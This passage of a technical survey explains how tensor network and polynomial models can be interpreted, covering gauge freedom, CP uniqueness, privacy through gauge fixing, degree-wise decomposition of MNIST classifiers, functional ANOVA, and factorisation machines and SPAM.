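The squares in the last core add up to 14, as they should, but the weights 1, 2 and 3 are no longer visible. If we first swap the two values of the bond index, which is also a gauge change, the same procedure gives $[x_2,\ 1]$ and the column $(2+3x_3,\ 1)$. These cores are much easier to read, but only because of the starting point we happened to use. *Fixed-Protocol Amortized MPS Tomography with Conformalized Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) proves more generally that two chains that represent the same thing can have different cores after QR normalisation. Comparing such cores entry by entry can suggest a difference between models where there is none.

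A form based on singular value decompositions removes more of the freedom. If the singular values at a bond all differ, only a sign for each value of the bond index remains in a chain of real numbers. In *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks*, Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues (2022) removed the signs as well. They built each new core from selected entries of the full tensor and the inverse of a small matrix of such entries, so the result depends only on the tensor. For the example, one such form is $[1,\ x_2]$ and $(1,\ 2+3x_3)$, where the numbers are the weights themselves. In a chain with larger bonds, however, the inverse mixes many weights into each entry, and a different selection of entries gives different cores. Researchers can use such a form to check whether two chains compute the same function, but not to find out what a particular value of a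 bond index stands for.

Networks with loops are harder to standardise. Valverde and colleagues note that chains and trees have exact orthogonality centres, whereas grids in general do not and often rely on approximate versions.

### Sums of products

The CP form has much less freedom. One can rescale the vectors within a term, provided the scale factors multiply to one, and list the terms in any order. Under mild conditions, these are the only changes that leave the tensor the same. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, link this uniqueness directly to interpretability and contrast the CP form with chains and trees, which lack this uniqueness.

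Uniqueness requires at least three indices. A tensor with two indices is a matrix, and if it equals $AB^\top$, it also equals $(AX)(X^{-1}B^\top)$ for any invertible $X$, which is the same problem as in the chain. With a third index, there is one matrix $AD_kB^\top$ for each value $k$ of that index, where $D_k$ is diagonal and $A$ and $B$ are the same for every $k$. If $A$, $B$ and $D_2$ are invertible, multiplying the first matrix by the inverse of the second gives $AD_1D_2^{-1}A^{-1}$, whose eigenvectors are the columns of $A$. If the eigenvalues all differ, they determine those columns up to scale.

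Joseph Kruskal's condition covers more general cases. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ hold the vectors of the $R$ terms as columns, with one matrix for each index of the tensor. Let $k_A$ be the largest number such that every set of $k_A$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent, and define $k_B$ and $k_C$ in the same way. The decomposition is unique up to order and scaling if

$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2.$$

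The three-feature function $x_1(1+2x_2) + 3x_1x_2x_3$ fails this test. Here $R = 2$, but both terms contain the factor $x_1$, so $k_A = 1$ and the left side is 5 instead of the required 6. The decomposition is in fact not unique, since $x_1 + x_1x_2(2+3x_3)$ is another sum of two products. Dropping $x_1$ from the first term gives $(1+2x_2) + 3x_1x_2x_3$, which passes with $2+2+2 = 6$ and has no other decomposition into two products.

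Nicholas Sidiropoulos and Rasmus Bro generalised Kruskal's condition to $m$ indices, where the right side becomes $2R + m - 1$. For 64 features and ten terms, the right side is 83. A feature contributes 2 to the left side if no two terms have proportional vectors for it, and 1 otherwise, so the condition holds if at least 19 of the 64 features contribute 2. Kruskal's condition is stricter than necessary. For a 10 × 10 × 10 tensor it allows at most 14 terms, while newer results that Borsoi and colleagues report give uniqueness for almost all tensors with up to 34 terms.

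These results concern a given tensor, and training may not produce the same tensor twice. Approximating a tensor in CP form is also ill-posed, and a best approximation may not exist. Even a unique term can be a product of 64 different curves. But uniqueness does make the terms a property of the function, so two people who decompose the same function into the same number of terms will get the same terms.

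### Hidden variables in non-negative networks

If a network represents a probability distribution and all its cores are non-negative, each bond index can be treated as a hidden random variable. *Probabilistic Graphical Models and Tensor Networks* (Miller, Roeder and Bradley, 2021) describes how to do this. Summing over the hidden variables gives back the original distribution. In a chain, the features to the left of a bond are independent of those to its right, given the hidden variable at that bond.

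The gauge freedom is smaller too. Only matrices that reorder and rescale the values of an index have both non-negative entries and a non-negative inverse, so only they are safe to insert into every such network. A particular network may allow others, however. Suppose $x_1 = 1$ in the example and the other two features can be 0 or 1. The function then takes the values 1, 1, 3 and 6, and dividing by 11 turns them into probabilities. Both the original cores and the version with $1-x_3$ are non-negative for all these inputs, but their hidden variables differ. In the original, the hidden variable takes its second value with probability 3/11, and only when both features are 1. In the other version, it is a copy of $x_3$ and takes its second value with probability 7/11. Both versions give the same distribution over $x_2$ and $x_3$, so data on these features cannot show which hidden variable is the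 real one.

The chains that Ran and Su treat as quantum states do not have hidden variables of this kind. These models, called Born machines, add up contributions that may be negative and then square the total. Contributions of 1 and $-1$ cancel, so the outcome has a probability of zero. Treating the bond index as a variable with a definite value requires squaring the contributions separately, which gives 2 before normalisation. Miller and colleagues compare this difference to the observer effect in quantum mechanics. Making every core non-negative limits the distributions that a network can represent, so they propose a hybrid in which the modeller chooses which bonds act as ordinary random variables.

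### Deep polynomial networks

Results on CP also help show when the function a neural network computes determines its weights, for some networks. In a polynomial network, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and each hidden layer then raises every result to a fixed power $r$. The function stays the same if we reorder the hidden units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by $\alpha$ and its outgoing weights by $\alpha^{-r}$. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, studied when these are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function.

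They are not always. With squares and a single output,

$$(x_1+x_2)^2 + (x_1-x_2)^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2,$$

so one network has two hidden units that mix the features, another has one unit per feature, and they compute the same thing. A second output that weights the units differently usually removes the ambiguity, for the same reason that a third index does in CP. For a network without bias terms, with $d_0$ inputs, $d_1$ hidden units and $d_2$ outputs, Usevich and colleagues give the sufficient condition

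$$r \ge \frac{2d_1 - \min(d_1,d_2)}{\min(d_0,d_1) - 1}.$$

With 64 units in every layer, squares are enough. With 64 inputs, 64 hidden units and one output, the condition requires cubes. With 10 inputs, 40 hidden units and 10 outputs, it requires the eighth power, although a lower power may also work because the condition is stricter than necessary.

Their main theorem extends this to deep networks. The whole network is identifiable if each pair of successive layers is identifiable on its own, even with the pair's number of inputs cut to the narrowest width so far. Networks whose layers never get wider are therefore identifiable under mild conditions, and networks with a bottleneck are identifiable if they do not widen too quickly afterwards.

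For deep networks, "identifiable" here means that only finitely many essentially different sets of weights give the same function, so there may be more than one. The theorem also holds for almost all weights, but not all. One exception is when two hidden units have proportional incoming weights, and training could produce something close to that.

### Hiding training data with the same freedom

Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues wanted to use gauge freedom to stop a published model from revealing facts about its training data. They first showed how a neural network can leak a fact irrelevant to its task. Suppose an irrelevant feature equals 1 for everyone in the training data. Training then pushes its weight and the bias towards opposite signs, so that they cancel. If the feature always equals $-1$, training pushes them towards the same sign. An attacker who sees the parameters can work out which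 value the feature had.

Their test used records of COVID-19 cases, from which the models predicted the outcome of the infection. The irrelevant feature was whether the date of the record was odd or even. They trained many models on data with more odd or more even dates, then trained another model to tell from a model's parameters which kind of date had been more common. When 80 per cent of the dates were of one kind, this attack was right about 78 per cent of the time, both for neural networks and for chains straight after training. Putting the chains into the form based on singular values reduced its success to about 56 per cent, so the signs that this form leaves undetermined still carried some information. Randomising the signs, or using the form that removes them, reduced it to chance. None of these changes affected the chains' predictions.

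The guarantee follows from the definition, because if the published cores depend only on the function, an attacker could compute anything they get from the cores from the function's outputs instead. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues proved that the map from the function to the cores is smooth, so a smooth attack on the cores becomes no less regular when it uses the outputs instead. They compare the result to obfuscation in cryptography, which aims to rewrite a program so that its text reveals no more than its behaviour does.

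The guarantee does not cover what an attacker can learn from the outputs. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues tested this in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026), using models that predict whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. They rounded the outputs of a logistic regression to a few levels, built a chain from the rounded values, and randomised its gauge. The attacker had to work out which of six groups of patients had been in the training data. The table shows the share of correct answers, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

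| What the attacker uses | Logistic regression | Chain, 2 output levels | Chain, 10 output levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no predictions | 82% | 67% | 77% |
| Exact scores | 91% | 82% | 87% |
| Parameters | 93% | 51% | 51% |
| Regression coefficients rebuilt from the scores | – | 75% | 81% |

The cores were useless to the attacker, but an attacker who knew that the chain imitated a logistic regression could use its output scores to rebuild approximate coefficients and attack those. Rounding to two levels gave more protection than rounding to ten, but it also reduced accuracy more. On the largest group, the AUC fell from 0.74 for the regression to 0.71 for the chain with ten levels and 0.68 with two.

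### Hiding the parameters and explaining the function

Valverde and colleagues write that gauge changes make a model's internal structure "harder to interpret or reverse-engineer". This is mostly compatible with the claim that tensor networks are transparent, because randomising the gauge scrambles only the entries of the cores, and explaining the function does not require those entries.

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues did both with the same kind of model. To measure a feature's influence, they averaged over all the other features and recorded how the score changed when that feature rose by one unit. After rescaling, the results for a chain built from a logistic regression matched the regression's coefficients almost perfectly. They could also fix the type of cancer and repeat the calculation without retraining, which the regression's single set of coefficients does not allow.

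The cores of a freshly trained chain contain traces of its training data. Fixing or randomising the gauge erases these traces, which removes the privacy risk but also destroys evidence of how the model was trained. An auditor might want to use that evidence to check whether the data were unbalanced.

Explanations of the function can also reveal training data. When Pareja Monturiol and colleagues fixed the cancer type to pancreatic, the other features had almost no influence. None of the pancreatic patients in the training data had responded to treatment, so the model gave all such patients a low score. A doctor needs to know this before relying on the model, but it also reveals how those patients responded, and no choice of gauge can hide it.

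## Image classifiers sorted by the degree of their interactions

Convy and Whaley wanted to know whether tensor networks use their exponentially many interactions. A chain for 8 by 8 images has $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ interaction weights, too many to read individually, so they grouped the weights of image classifiers by degree and measured what each group contributed to the predictions.

### Splitting a prediction by degree

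Their interaction decomposition writes a prediction as

$$f(x) = d_0 + d_1(x) + d_2(x) + \cdots + d_m(x),$$

where $d_j$ is the sum of all terms that multiply exactly $j$ features. For the function $x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$, the parts are $d_1 = x_1$, $d_2 = 2x_1x_2$ and $d_3 = 3x_1x_2x_3$. An image of 64 pixels has only 65 parts, but $d_{32}$ alone contains about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ products, so a computer cannot add them up one at a time.

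Convy and Whaley keep the degrees apart during the contraction instead. For an ordinary prediction, the computer moves along the chain with a single row of numbers. Here it carries a separate row $r_j$ for each degree, and at feature $x_k$ it updates them all by the rule

$$r_j \leftarrow r_j A^{(k)}_0 + x_k\, r_{j-1} A^{(k)}_1.$$

Including $x_k$ in a product raises its degree by one, and leaving it out keeps the degree the same. With the cores of the three-feature example, the rows change as follows.

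| After feature | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $[0]$ | $[x_1]$ | – | – |
| $x_2$ | $[0,\ 0]$ | $[x_1,\ 0]$ | $[2x_1x_2,\ 3x_1x_2]$ | – |
| $x_3$ | $0$ | $x_1$ | $2x_1x_2$ | $3x_1x_2x_3$ |

Each of the $m$ steps handles at most $m+1$ rows, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of features. In a tree, the last step merges two halves of 32 pixels and combines every degree on one side with every degree on the other, for a total of 1,089 pairs. Anyone interested only in degrees up to eight can drop the higher rows at each step.

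### What the trained classifiers used

Convy and Whaley trained rings and trees with a bond dimension of 20 on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST. They shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels and scaled the pixel values to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, which made training more stable. The ring has 51,200 parameters and the tree 250,560. For each network and dataset, they trained ten models from different random starting values, with all degrees included. They split the predictions by degree only after training, on the test images. Their code, which *Interaction Decomposition for Tensor Network Machine Learning* (2022) explains step by step, also crops the black border before shrinking an image.

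They then added up the parts from degree 0 upwards and recorded how accurate the running total was.

| Network and data | Accuracy with degrees 0 to 10 | Accuracy with all degrees | Degree at which accuracy levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, MNIST | 88% | 98.31% | 31 |
| Tree, MNIST | 74% | 98.49% | 38 |
| Ring, Fashion-MNIST | 28% | 82.73% | 44 |
| Tree, Fashion-MNIST | 24% | 83.43% | 54 |

The high degrees clearly matter to these models, but they classify very poorly on their own. Most parts $d_j$, used alone, were right about 10 per cent of the time, which is chance with ten classes. On Fashion-MNIST, only degrees 1 and 2 did better than 12 per cent. Convy and Whaley conclude that the higher degrees mainly correct the running total of the lower ones. The sizes of the parts support this. On Fashion-MNIST, they peaked at between 100 and 10,000 around degrees 17 to 23. The final outputs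 have to lie roughly between 0 and 1, so very large contributions must cancel.

This makes it hard to explain such a model by its simplest terms. Even a perfect list of all the interactions up to degree ten would describe a Fashion-MNIST classifier that is wrong about three times in four. The sizes of the parts also differed by a factor of 10 or even 100 between models with the same design, the same training data and nearly the same accuracy. The split by degree therefore describes one trained model and may reveal little about the images.

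### Networks limited to low degrees

Convy and Whaley next trained tree networks that compute only low-degree interactions. The table compares them with full trees cut off at the same degree after training.

| Highest degree | MNIST, full tree cut off | MNIST, limited tree | Fashion-MNIST, full tree cut off | Fashion-MNIST, limited tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7% | 84.76% | 17.8% | 71.63% |
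| 2 | 42% | 96.39% | 21.0% | 80.09% |
| 4 | 61% | 98.36% | 21% | 82.78% |
| 6 | 71% | 98.51% | 22% | 83.18% |
| 8 | 72% | 98.57% | 22% | 83.37% |
| 10 | 74% | 98.54% | 24% | 83.31% |
| 64 (all) | 98.49% | – | 83.43% | – |

On MNIST the tree limited to degree 8 beat the full tree by 0.08 percentage points, or eight of the 10,000 test images. More importantly, it lost no accuracy despite omitting more than 99.9999999 per cent of the products, so the task does not require the high degrees that the full models use. Convy and Whaley suggest two reasons why the full tree might do slightly worse. It may overfit, or, because the same cores generate all the weights, avoiding harmful high-degree weights may result in poor low-degree ones.

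Regression models in the study became more accurate when they included interactions among more pixels. A regression with a freely chosen weight for each of the 2,081 products of up to two pixels reached 96.47 per cent on MNIST and 80.20 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. With all 679,121 products of up to four pixels, it reached 98.46 and 82.33 per cent. A convolutional neural network did better than every tensor network, with 99.27 and 86.64 per cent. These 2022 results are for very small images, and they do not show that low degrees would be enough for larger ones.

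*A block-sparse Tensor Train Format for sample-efficient high-dimensional Polynomial Regression* (Götte, Schneider and Trunschke, 2021) had already limited the degree of a chain in another way, although Convy and Whaley believed that degree-limited networks were new. It gives each value of a bond index a fixed degree. A core's constant part may connect only values of equal degree, its slope may connect a value only to one that is one degree higher, and all other entries are zero. Physicists had long used the same device to keep the number of particles fixed. Götte and colleagues wanted to reduce the training data needed, because the known worst-case guarantees for an ordinary chain require about as much data as those for the full table of weights. On suitable problems, their format also needed almost ten times fewer parameters. *A comparison study of supervised learning techniques* (2024)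 adopts the format for the further reason that the high-degree terms of an ordinary chain can cause numerical instability.

A low-degree model can still need large bonds, as the 32 pairs with partners in opposite halves of the chain showed. Convy (2023), in *Interrogating the Tensor Network Regression Model*, found that even low-degree regression needs an impractically large bond dimension if the weights can be arbitrary. For products of four pixels with two on each side of the middle cut, the weights form a 496 by 496 matrix, whose rank can be as high as 496. A tree with bond dimension 20 can therefore represent only a small fraction of the possible degree-four models. It still came within 0.1 points of the unrestricted degree-four regression on MNIST and did slightly better than it on Fashion-MNIST, so the weights these tasks need must be far from arbitrary.

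A limit of eight still leaves far too many weights for a person to read. There are about 5.1 billion products of up to eight pixels, and reading their weights at one per second would take more than 160 years. Of the accurate models here, only the regression on single pixels and pairs has few enough weights for a person to look through, at 2,081 per class. It is about two points less accurate than the limited tree on MNIST and three points less accurate on Fashion-MNIST.

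### Where zero lies

The degree of a term also depends on the coding of the features. Recoding the two drugs as $+1$ and $-1$ gave each a separate effect, and simply moving the zero of a feature's scale does the same. If $x = z + c$, then

$$x_1x_2 = z_1z_2 + cz_1 + cz_2 + c^2.$$

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that rewriting a function can also make separate effects disappear. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ seems to have two separate effects and an interaction, but it equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, which has no separate effects.

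Convy and Whaley code mid-grey as zero and the black background as $-0.5$. If the background were zero instead, every product of eight pixels would expand into 256 products with degrees from 0 to 8. The individual parts $d_j$, and the degrees of 31 to 54 at which accuracy levelled off, therefore depend on how the pixels are coded.

The results for the limited networks are more robust to the choice of zero. Moving zero never creates a product of more features than the model already had, so a model limited to degree eight stays within degree eight. Its bonds do not grow either, because the move only adds a multiple of the slope to each constant part.

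Convy and Whaley trained trees that use only products of exactly eight pixels, and these reached a surprising 98.53 per cent on MNIST. The choice of zero may also explain this result. Pixels near the corners of a digit image are almost always black. When black is $-0.5$, multiplying a product of four pixels by four such corner pixels only divides it by 16, so an eight-pixel term can represent a four-pixel term. If black were zero, the same eight-pixel term would be zero.

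### Centring effects on the data

The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance) replaces the arbitrary zero with averages over the data. Its constant is the average prediction. The effect of one feature is the average prediction for a given value of that feature, minus the constant. The effect of a pair is the average prediction for given values of both, minus the constant and the two separate effects. In general, for a set $S$ of independent features,

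$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_S] - \sum_{R \subsetneq S} f_R(x_R),$$

where the sum runs over all smaller sets $R$ inside $S$, including the empty one. *Worst-Case Completion of Tensors with Approximately Few ANOVA Terms* (2026) applies the same definition to the entries of a tensor by giving all values of an index equal weight.

When the features are independent, every effect averages to zero, no two effects are correlated, and the variances of the effects add up to the variance of the predictions. Each effect's share of that variance is called its Sobol index. We can find the effects of a multilinear function by writing each feature as its mean plus a deviation, multiplying out, and collecting terms. The next table shows this calculation for $x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$ when each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

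| Term | Original weight | Weight after centring | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 2.75 | 47.5% |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1.75 | 19.2% |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.75 | 3.5% |
| $x_1x_2$ | 2 | 3.5 | 19.2% |
| $x_1x_3$ | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5% |
| $x_2x_3$ | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5% |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 3 | 3.5% |

The triple has the largest original weight but accounts for only 3.5 per cent of the variance, while $x_2$ has no weight alone but accounts for 19 per cent. The shares also change with the data. If each feature is 1 nine times in ten, the single-feature effects of the same function account for 94 per cent of the variance instead of 70. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that effects can be understood only together with a data distribution.

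Centring can hide what a feature does on its own. If half the patients take each of the two drugs that are harmless alone but dangerous together, independently of the other, the variance of the risk $x_1x_2$ splits into three equal shares, one for each drug and one for the interaction. Each drug has a separate effect because patients who take it have a higher average risk, since half of them also take the other. But a doctor would be wrong to read that effect as the danger of taking one drug alone. The original weights, with zero meaning "no drug", correctly show that neither drug is dangerous alone. Lengerich and colleagues also point out that, after centring, the logical functions "both" and "at least one" have the same separate effects, and their interactions differ only in sign.

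Measuring weights from the inputs' averages is useful for finding what drives a model's predictions across a population. To find the effect of a change from a meaningful baseline, the weights need to be measured from that baseline. Grey pixels have no obvious baseline, which makes the case for centring stronger.

### Computing the shares from a chain

Every subset of the features has its own effect, so a method that handles effects individually soon runs out of memory. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report this problem in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* for an earlier design that had to fix its list of effects before training. Their version searches for high-order effects during training. Ballester-Ripoll, Paredes and Pajarola (2017) showed in *Sobol Tensor Trains for Global Sensitivity Analysis* that, when features are independent, a tensor train can instead hold every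 subset's share of the variance at once.

For each core separately, the method averages the matrices over the values of the core's feature, then subtracts this average from the matrix for each value. It uses the average for a feature outside the subset and the difference for one inside it. In a chain with the $[1, x]$ map, this replaces the constant part $A_0$ with $A_0 + \mu A_1$, where $\mu$ is the feature's mean, and leaves the slope unchanged. In the three-feature example, the constant part of the last core changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$, so the centred weight of $x_1x_2$ is $1 \cdot [2, 3] \cdot (1, 0.5) = 3.5$, as in the table.

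The variance of a term is the square of its centred weight times the variances of its features. Squaring every entry of a chain gives another chain whose bond dimension is at most the square of the original, so bonds of 20 would become bonds of at most 400. Dividing by the total variance then gives a Sobol tensor train, in which multiplying one small matrix per feature gives any subset's share of the variance.

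In *Tensor Approximation of Advanced Metrics for Sensitivity Analysis*, Ballester-Ripoll, Paredes and Pajarola (2017) get the total for each degree by contracting this chain with another that counts the features in each subset. The counter does the same job as the separate rows in Convy and Whaley's method, but it adds up shares of variance, which cannot be negative or cancel each other. The parts therefore could not be as large as those in the Fashion-MNIST classifiers, which mostly cancel.

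One of their tests shows how much a low-degree analysis can miss. The function is a product of 20 factors, one per variable, so its chain has bond dimension one. Single variables and pairs together account for less than 9 per cent of the variance, and reaching 95 per cent requires including interactions of up to eight variables. Building the chain and computing all the measures took 3.8 seconds and 59,400 evaluations of the function. A standard sampling method needed 150 million evaluations to estimate each variable's total influence to within about 10 per cent.

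High-order effects also appear in practice. Ballester-Ripoll and colleagues measured how 14 settings affect the time a graphics processor takes to multiply two large matrices. They timed 12,080 of the 1.3 million possible combinations and fitted a chain with 2,224 numbers, whose error on new combinations was about 3.4 per cent. The separate effects of the 14 settings together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of the running time. The largest single share, 8.4 per cent, came from a group of three settings. They found such groups with an approximate search for the largest entry of the chain.

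This method assumes that the inputs are independent, which doesn't hold for the image classifiers because neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other. Drawing each pixel separately from its own distribution would produce noise instead of digits or clothes. The shares would be exact, but they would describe how the classifier behaves on that noise.

Lengerich and colleagues use a version of functional ANOVA that allows for dependent features. They store each effect as a table, subtract the weighted average from every row and column, and add it to the tables for smaller groups of features, repeating this until every average is zero. The weights estimate how often each combination of feature values occurs in the data. The procedure doesn't change the model's predictions. When they applied it to models already trained on real datasets, some effects changed so much that they contradicted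 the original interpretation.

*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) applies this procedure to models made of shallow decision trees, which have few enough effects to list. The procedure has to start with the largest groups, because what it removes from them changes the effects of the smaller ones. For a classifier limited to degree eight, it would have to process 4.4 billion tables, each covering eight pixels, before the effect of any pair was final.

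## Models that factorise each order of interaction separately

Convy and Whaley's trees lost no accuracy on MNIST when limited to products of at most eight pixels, so it makes sense to set a maximum degree before training. One family of models does this and uses a separate tensor for each degree up to that maximum. If the maximum is two, the model has one weight per feature and one per pair, and in many datasets there are few enough weights to list.

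### Factorisation machines

The ancestor of these models is the factorisation machine, which Steffen Rendle introduced in 2010. It predicts

$$\hat y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle p_i, p_j\rangle\, x_i x_j,$$

where each feature has a short vector $p_i$ and the weight of a pair is the dot product of its two vectors. With 100,000 features there are about five billion pairs, but vectors of length ten need only a million numbers.

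The vectors also provide weights for pairs that never occur together in the training data. If a user has not rated a particular film, the user's other ratings and other people's ratings of the film are enough to fit both vectors. Blondel, Fujino and colleagues (2016), in *Higher-Order Factorization Machines*, call this property crucial for recommender systems. However, someone reading the model cannot tell from the weight alone whether it was inferred for an unseen pair or based on thousands of examples.

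Rendle also defined versions for higher orders but gave no algorithm for training them. Blondel and colleagues gave the first efficient training algorithms. They list interpretability as an advantage of these models, since one can calculate the weight of any combination of features from the vectors. They compute a prediction by going through the features in turn and keeping one running total per degree, as Convy and Whaley later did when splitting a chain's predictions. A component of order $t$ is therefore a chain with a bond dimension of at most $t+1$.

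### Scalable Polynomial Additive Models

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, proposed a related model called SPAM, short for Scalable Polynomial Additive Models. Its prediction is

$$P(x) = b + \langle u_1, x\rangle + \sum_{k=1}^{r_2} \lambda_{2k}\langle u_{2k}, x\rangle^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{r_3} \lambda_{3k}\langle u_{3k}, x\rangle^3 + \cdots$$

Each component takes a weighted sum of all the features, raises it to a power and multiplies the result by a number $\lambda$. The components of one order together form a symmetric tensor in CP form, which means that swapping its indices changes nothing. For pairs the tensor is a matrix with entries

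$$w_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_k u_{ki} u_{kj}.$$

Since $x_ix_j$ and $x_jx_i$ are the same product, its total weight in the polynomial is $2w_{ij}$.

Squaring a sum also produces the squares of single features, which a factorisation machine leaves out. *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (Blondel, Ishihata and colleagues, 2016) describes both kinds of model in one framework and shows why the sign of $\lambda$ matters for even orders. If every pair among 64 features has a weight of $-1$, one component with a negative $\lambda$ can represent all the pairs, but a standard factorisation machine, which fixes $\lambda$ at 1, needs 63 components.

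Dubey and colleagues scale all features to lie between 0 and 1, so their products are small. For example, 0.5 times 0.6 is 0.3. To keep the orders on a similar scale, they take the square root of each feature before forming pairs and the cube root before forming triples. The product in the example then becomes $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6}$, or about 0.55. The change makes no difference for features that are 0 or 1, but for other features the model is no longer multilinear. A second version replaces the roots with a learned curve for each feature, so the effect of a pair is its weight times the values of two curves.

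### How far pairs are enough

The table shows some of the results. The housing task is to predict house prices in Californian districts, and the FICO task is to predict credit risk. The models classify forest types in CoverType, message topics in Newsgroups and bird species in CUB. A dash means Dubey and colleagues give no result.

| Model | Housing (error) | FICO (AUC) | CoverType (accuracy) | Newsgroups (accuracy) | CUB (accuracy) |
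|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.735 | 0.791 | 72.5% | 82.4% | 74.5% |
| Regression on all pairs | 0.729 | 0.791 | 76.0% | – | 76.2% |
| Neural additive model | 0.572 | 0.799 | 73.6% | – | 76.3% |
| Boosted additive model with pairs | 0.492 | 0.800 | – | – | – |
| XGBoost | 0.443 | 0.793 | 88.6% | – | 71.9% |
| Neural network | 0.501 | 0.794 | 96.9% | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| SPAM, pairs | 0.647 | 0.794 | 77.3% | 84.7% | 77.9% |
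| SPAM, pairs, learned curves | 0.491 | 0.801 | 77.7% | – | 77.6% |
| SPAM, triples, learned curves | 0.487 | 0.802 | 88.6% | – | 77.5% |

SPAM with pairs matched or nearly matched the neural network on six of seven tasks, counting two further image datasets. It fell short on CoverType, where adding triples raised accuracy by almost 11 points. Giving each feature eight curves instead of one raised accuracy further, to 94.1 per cent, so the missing interaction orders were not the only problem.

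SPAM with pairs did less well against boosted trees. XGBoost had a clearly lower error on the housing data, and it beat SPAM on six of nine additional datasets. Some of those differences were tiny, but on Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, XGBoost misclassified 23.3 per cent of cases and SPAM 27.5 per cent. SPAM beat both additive models in that comparison on eight of the nine datasets.

Low rank cannot explain all of SPAM's success. The rank of a pair matrix is at most the number of features, which is eight for the housing data and 23 for FICO. The smallest rank limit that Dubey and colleagues tried was 25, so it did not constrain the model on either dataset. Yet even without learned curves, SPAM with pairs had a much lower error on the housing data than ordinary regression on all pairs. The rescaling of the features may explain the difference.

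For the bird images, a convolutional neural network first detects attributes such as wing colour, and SPAM takes these as its inputs. One can see how SPAM combines the attributes, but not how the network detected them.

### What the components hide

The weights of a SPAM model are easy to calculate, but its components can be misleading. Take again the two drugs that are dangerous only together, with risk $x_1x_2$. As a sum of squares, this is

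$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The interaction is now split into two components, neither of which represents it alone. For a patient who takes only one drug, the first component gives a risk of ¼ and the second cancels it. Only the formula for $w_{12}$ combines them correctly: $\tfrac14 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 - \tfrac14 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) = \tfrac12$, which doubles to a weight of 1.

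Because $x^2 = x$ when a feature is 0 or 1, the same risk has another form:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12x_1 - \tfrac12x_2.$$

This needs only one component, but the first-order weights are now $-\tfrac12$. The squares inside the component cancel these weights exactly, so neither drug alone changes the risk, although someone reading only the weights would conclude that each drug lowers it by $\tfrac12$. Taking square roots creates the same ambiguity for any feature between 0 and 1, since the square of $\sqrt{x_i}$ is $x_i$. In a SPAM model with pairs, the separate effect of a feature is its first-order weight plus $\sum_k \lambda_k u_{ki}^2$.

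Higher orders hide more. Without the rescaling, and if the features can take any value, a single product of three features needs four components:

$$24\,x_1x_2x_3 = (x_1+x_2+x_3)^3 - (x_1+x_2-x_3)^3 - (x_1-x_2+x_3)^3 - (-x_1+x_2+x_3)^3.$$

A product of eight features needs 128 components. CP decompositions are often unique from order three upwards, but this one is not, because replacing $x_1$ with $2x_1$ and $x_2$ with $x_2/2$ on the right gives four different components with the same total. A factorisation machine avoids this problem because it includes only products of distinct features, so one vector with three nonzero entries is enough for a product of three features.

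### Low rank is not sparsity

A low-rank model can be stored in few numbers, and a sparse model has few nonzero weights to read, but these properties often conflict. The single component $(x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_{64})^2$ contains only 64 numbers but gives a weight to all 2,016 pairs of features. If the 64 features instead interact only in 32 separate pairs, there are just 32 weights to read, but a factorisation machine needs 32 components to represent them.

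One way to get a sparse model is to penalise the absolute values of the numbers in the vectors, so that many become zero. Atarashi, Oyama and Kurihara (2020), in *Factorization Machines with Regularization for Sparse Feature Interactions*, tested what this does to the pair weights. They gave each of 200 features a vector of 30 random numbers and applied the usual penalties at many strengths. In most cases, either every pair kept a nonzero weight or none did.

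A rough calculation shows why. Ignoring exact cancellations, a pair's weight becomes zero only if no component contains both features. If a random half of the numbers are zero, a given component contains both with probability ¼, so the chance that none of the 30 components contains both is $0.75^{30}$, or about 0.0002. Only about four of the 19,900 pairs would then have zero weight.

Penalising the pair weights directly would take too much computation, because each step would have to calculate all of them. Atarashi and colleagues instead penalise the square of the sum of absolute values in each component. Expanding that square produces a term $|p_i||p_j|$ for every pair, so the penalty limits the total size of the pair weights without calculating each one. In their tests on artificial data, only this penalty selected the relevant interactions.

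The simpler penalty can still work on trained models. Dubey and colleagues applied it to a SPAM model for the CUB bird dataset and found that 6 per cent of the possible pairs were enough for competitive accuracy. With 278 attributes, that is still about 2,300 pairs. Keeping every pair among a quarter of the attributes would give roughly the same number, so it is unclear from this figure whether the penalty selected interactions or only features. In their user study, Dubey and colleagues showed participants only the few largest terms for each image.

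### Choosing the order in advance

An exponential machine needs no limit on degree, but the same cores determine the weights of all degrees. SPAM has separate components for each order. Training can still shift effects between orders, as the drug example shows, but a model limited to pairs contains no three-feature interactions for a reader to miss.

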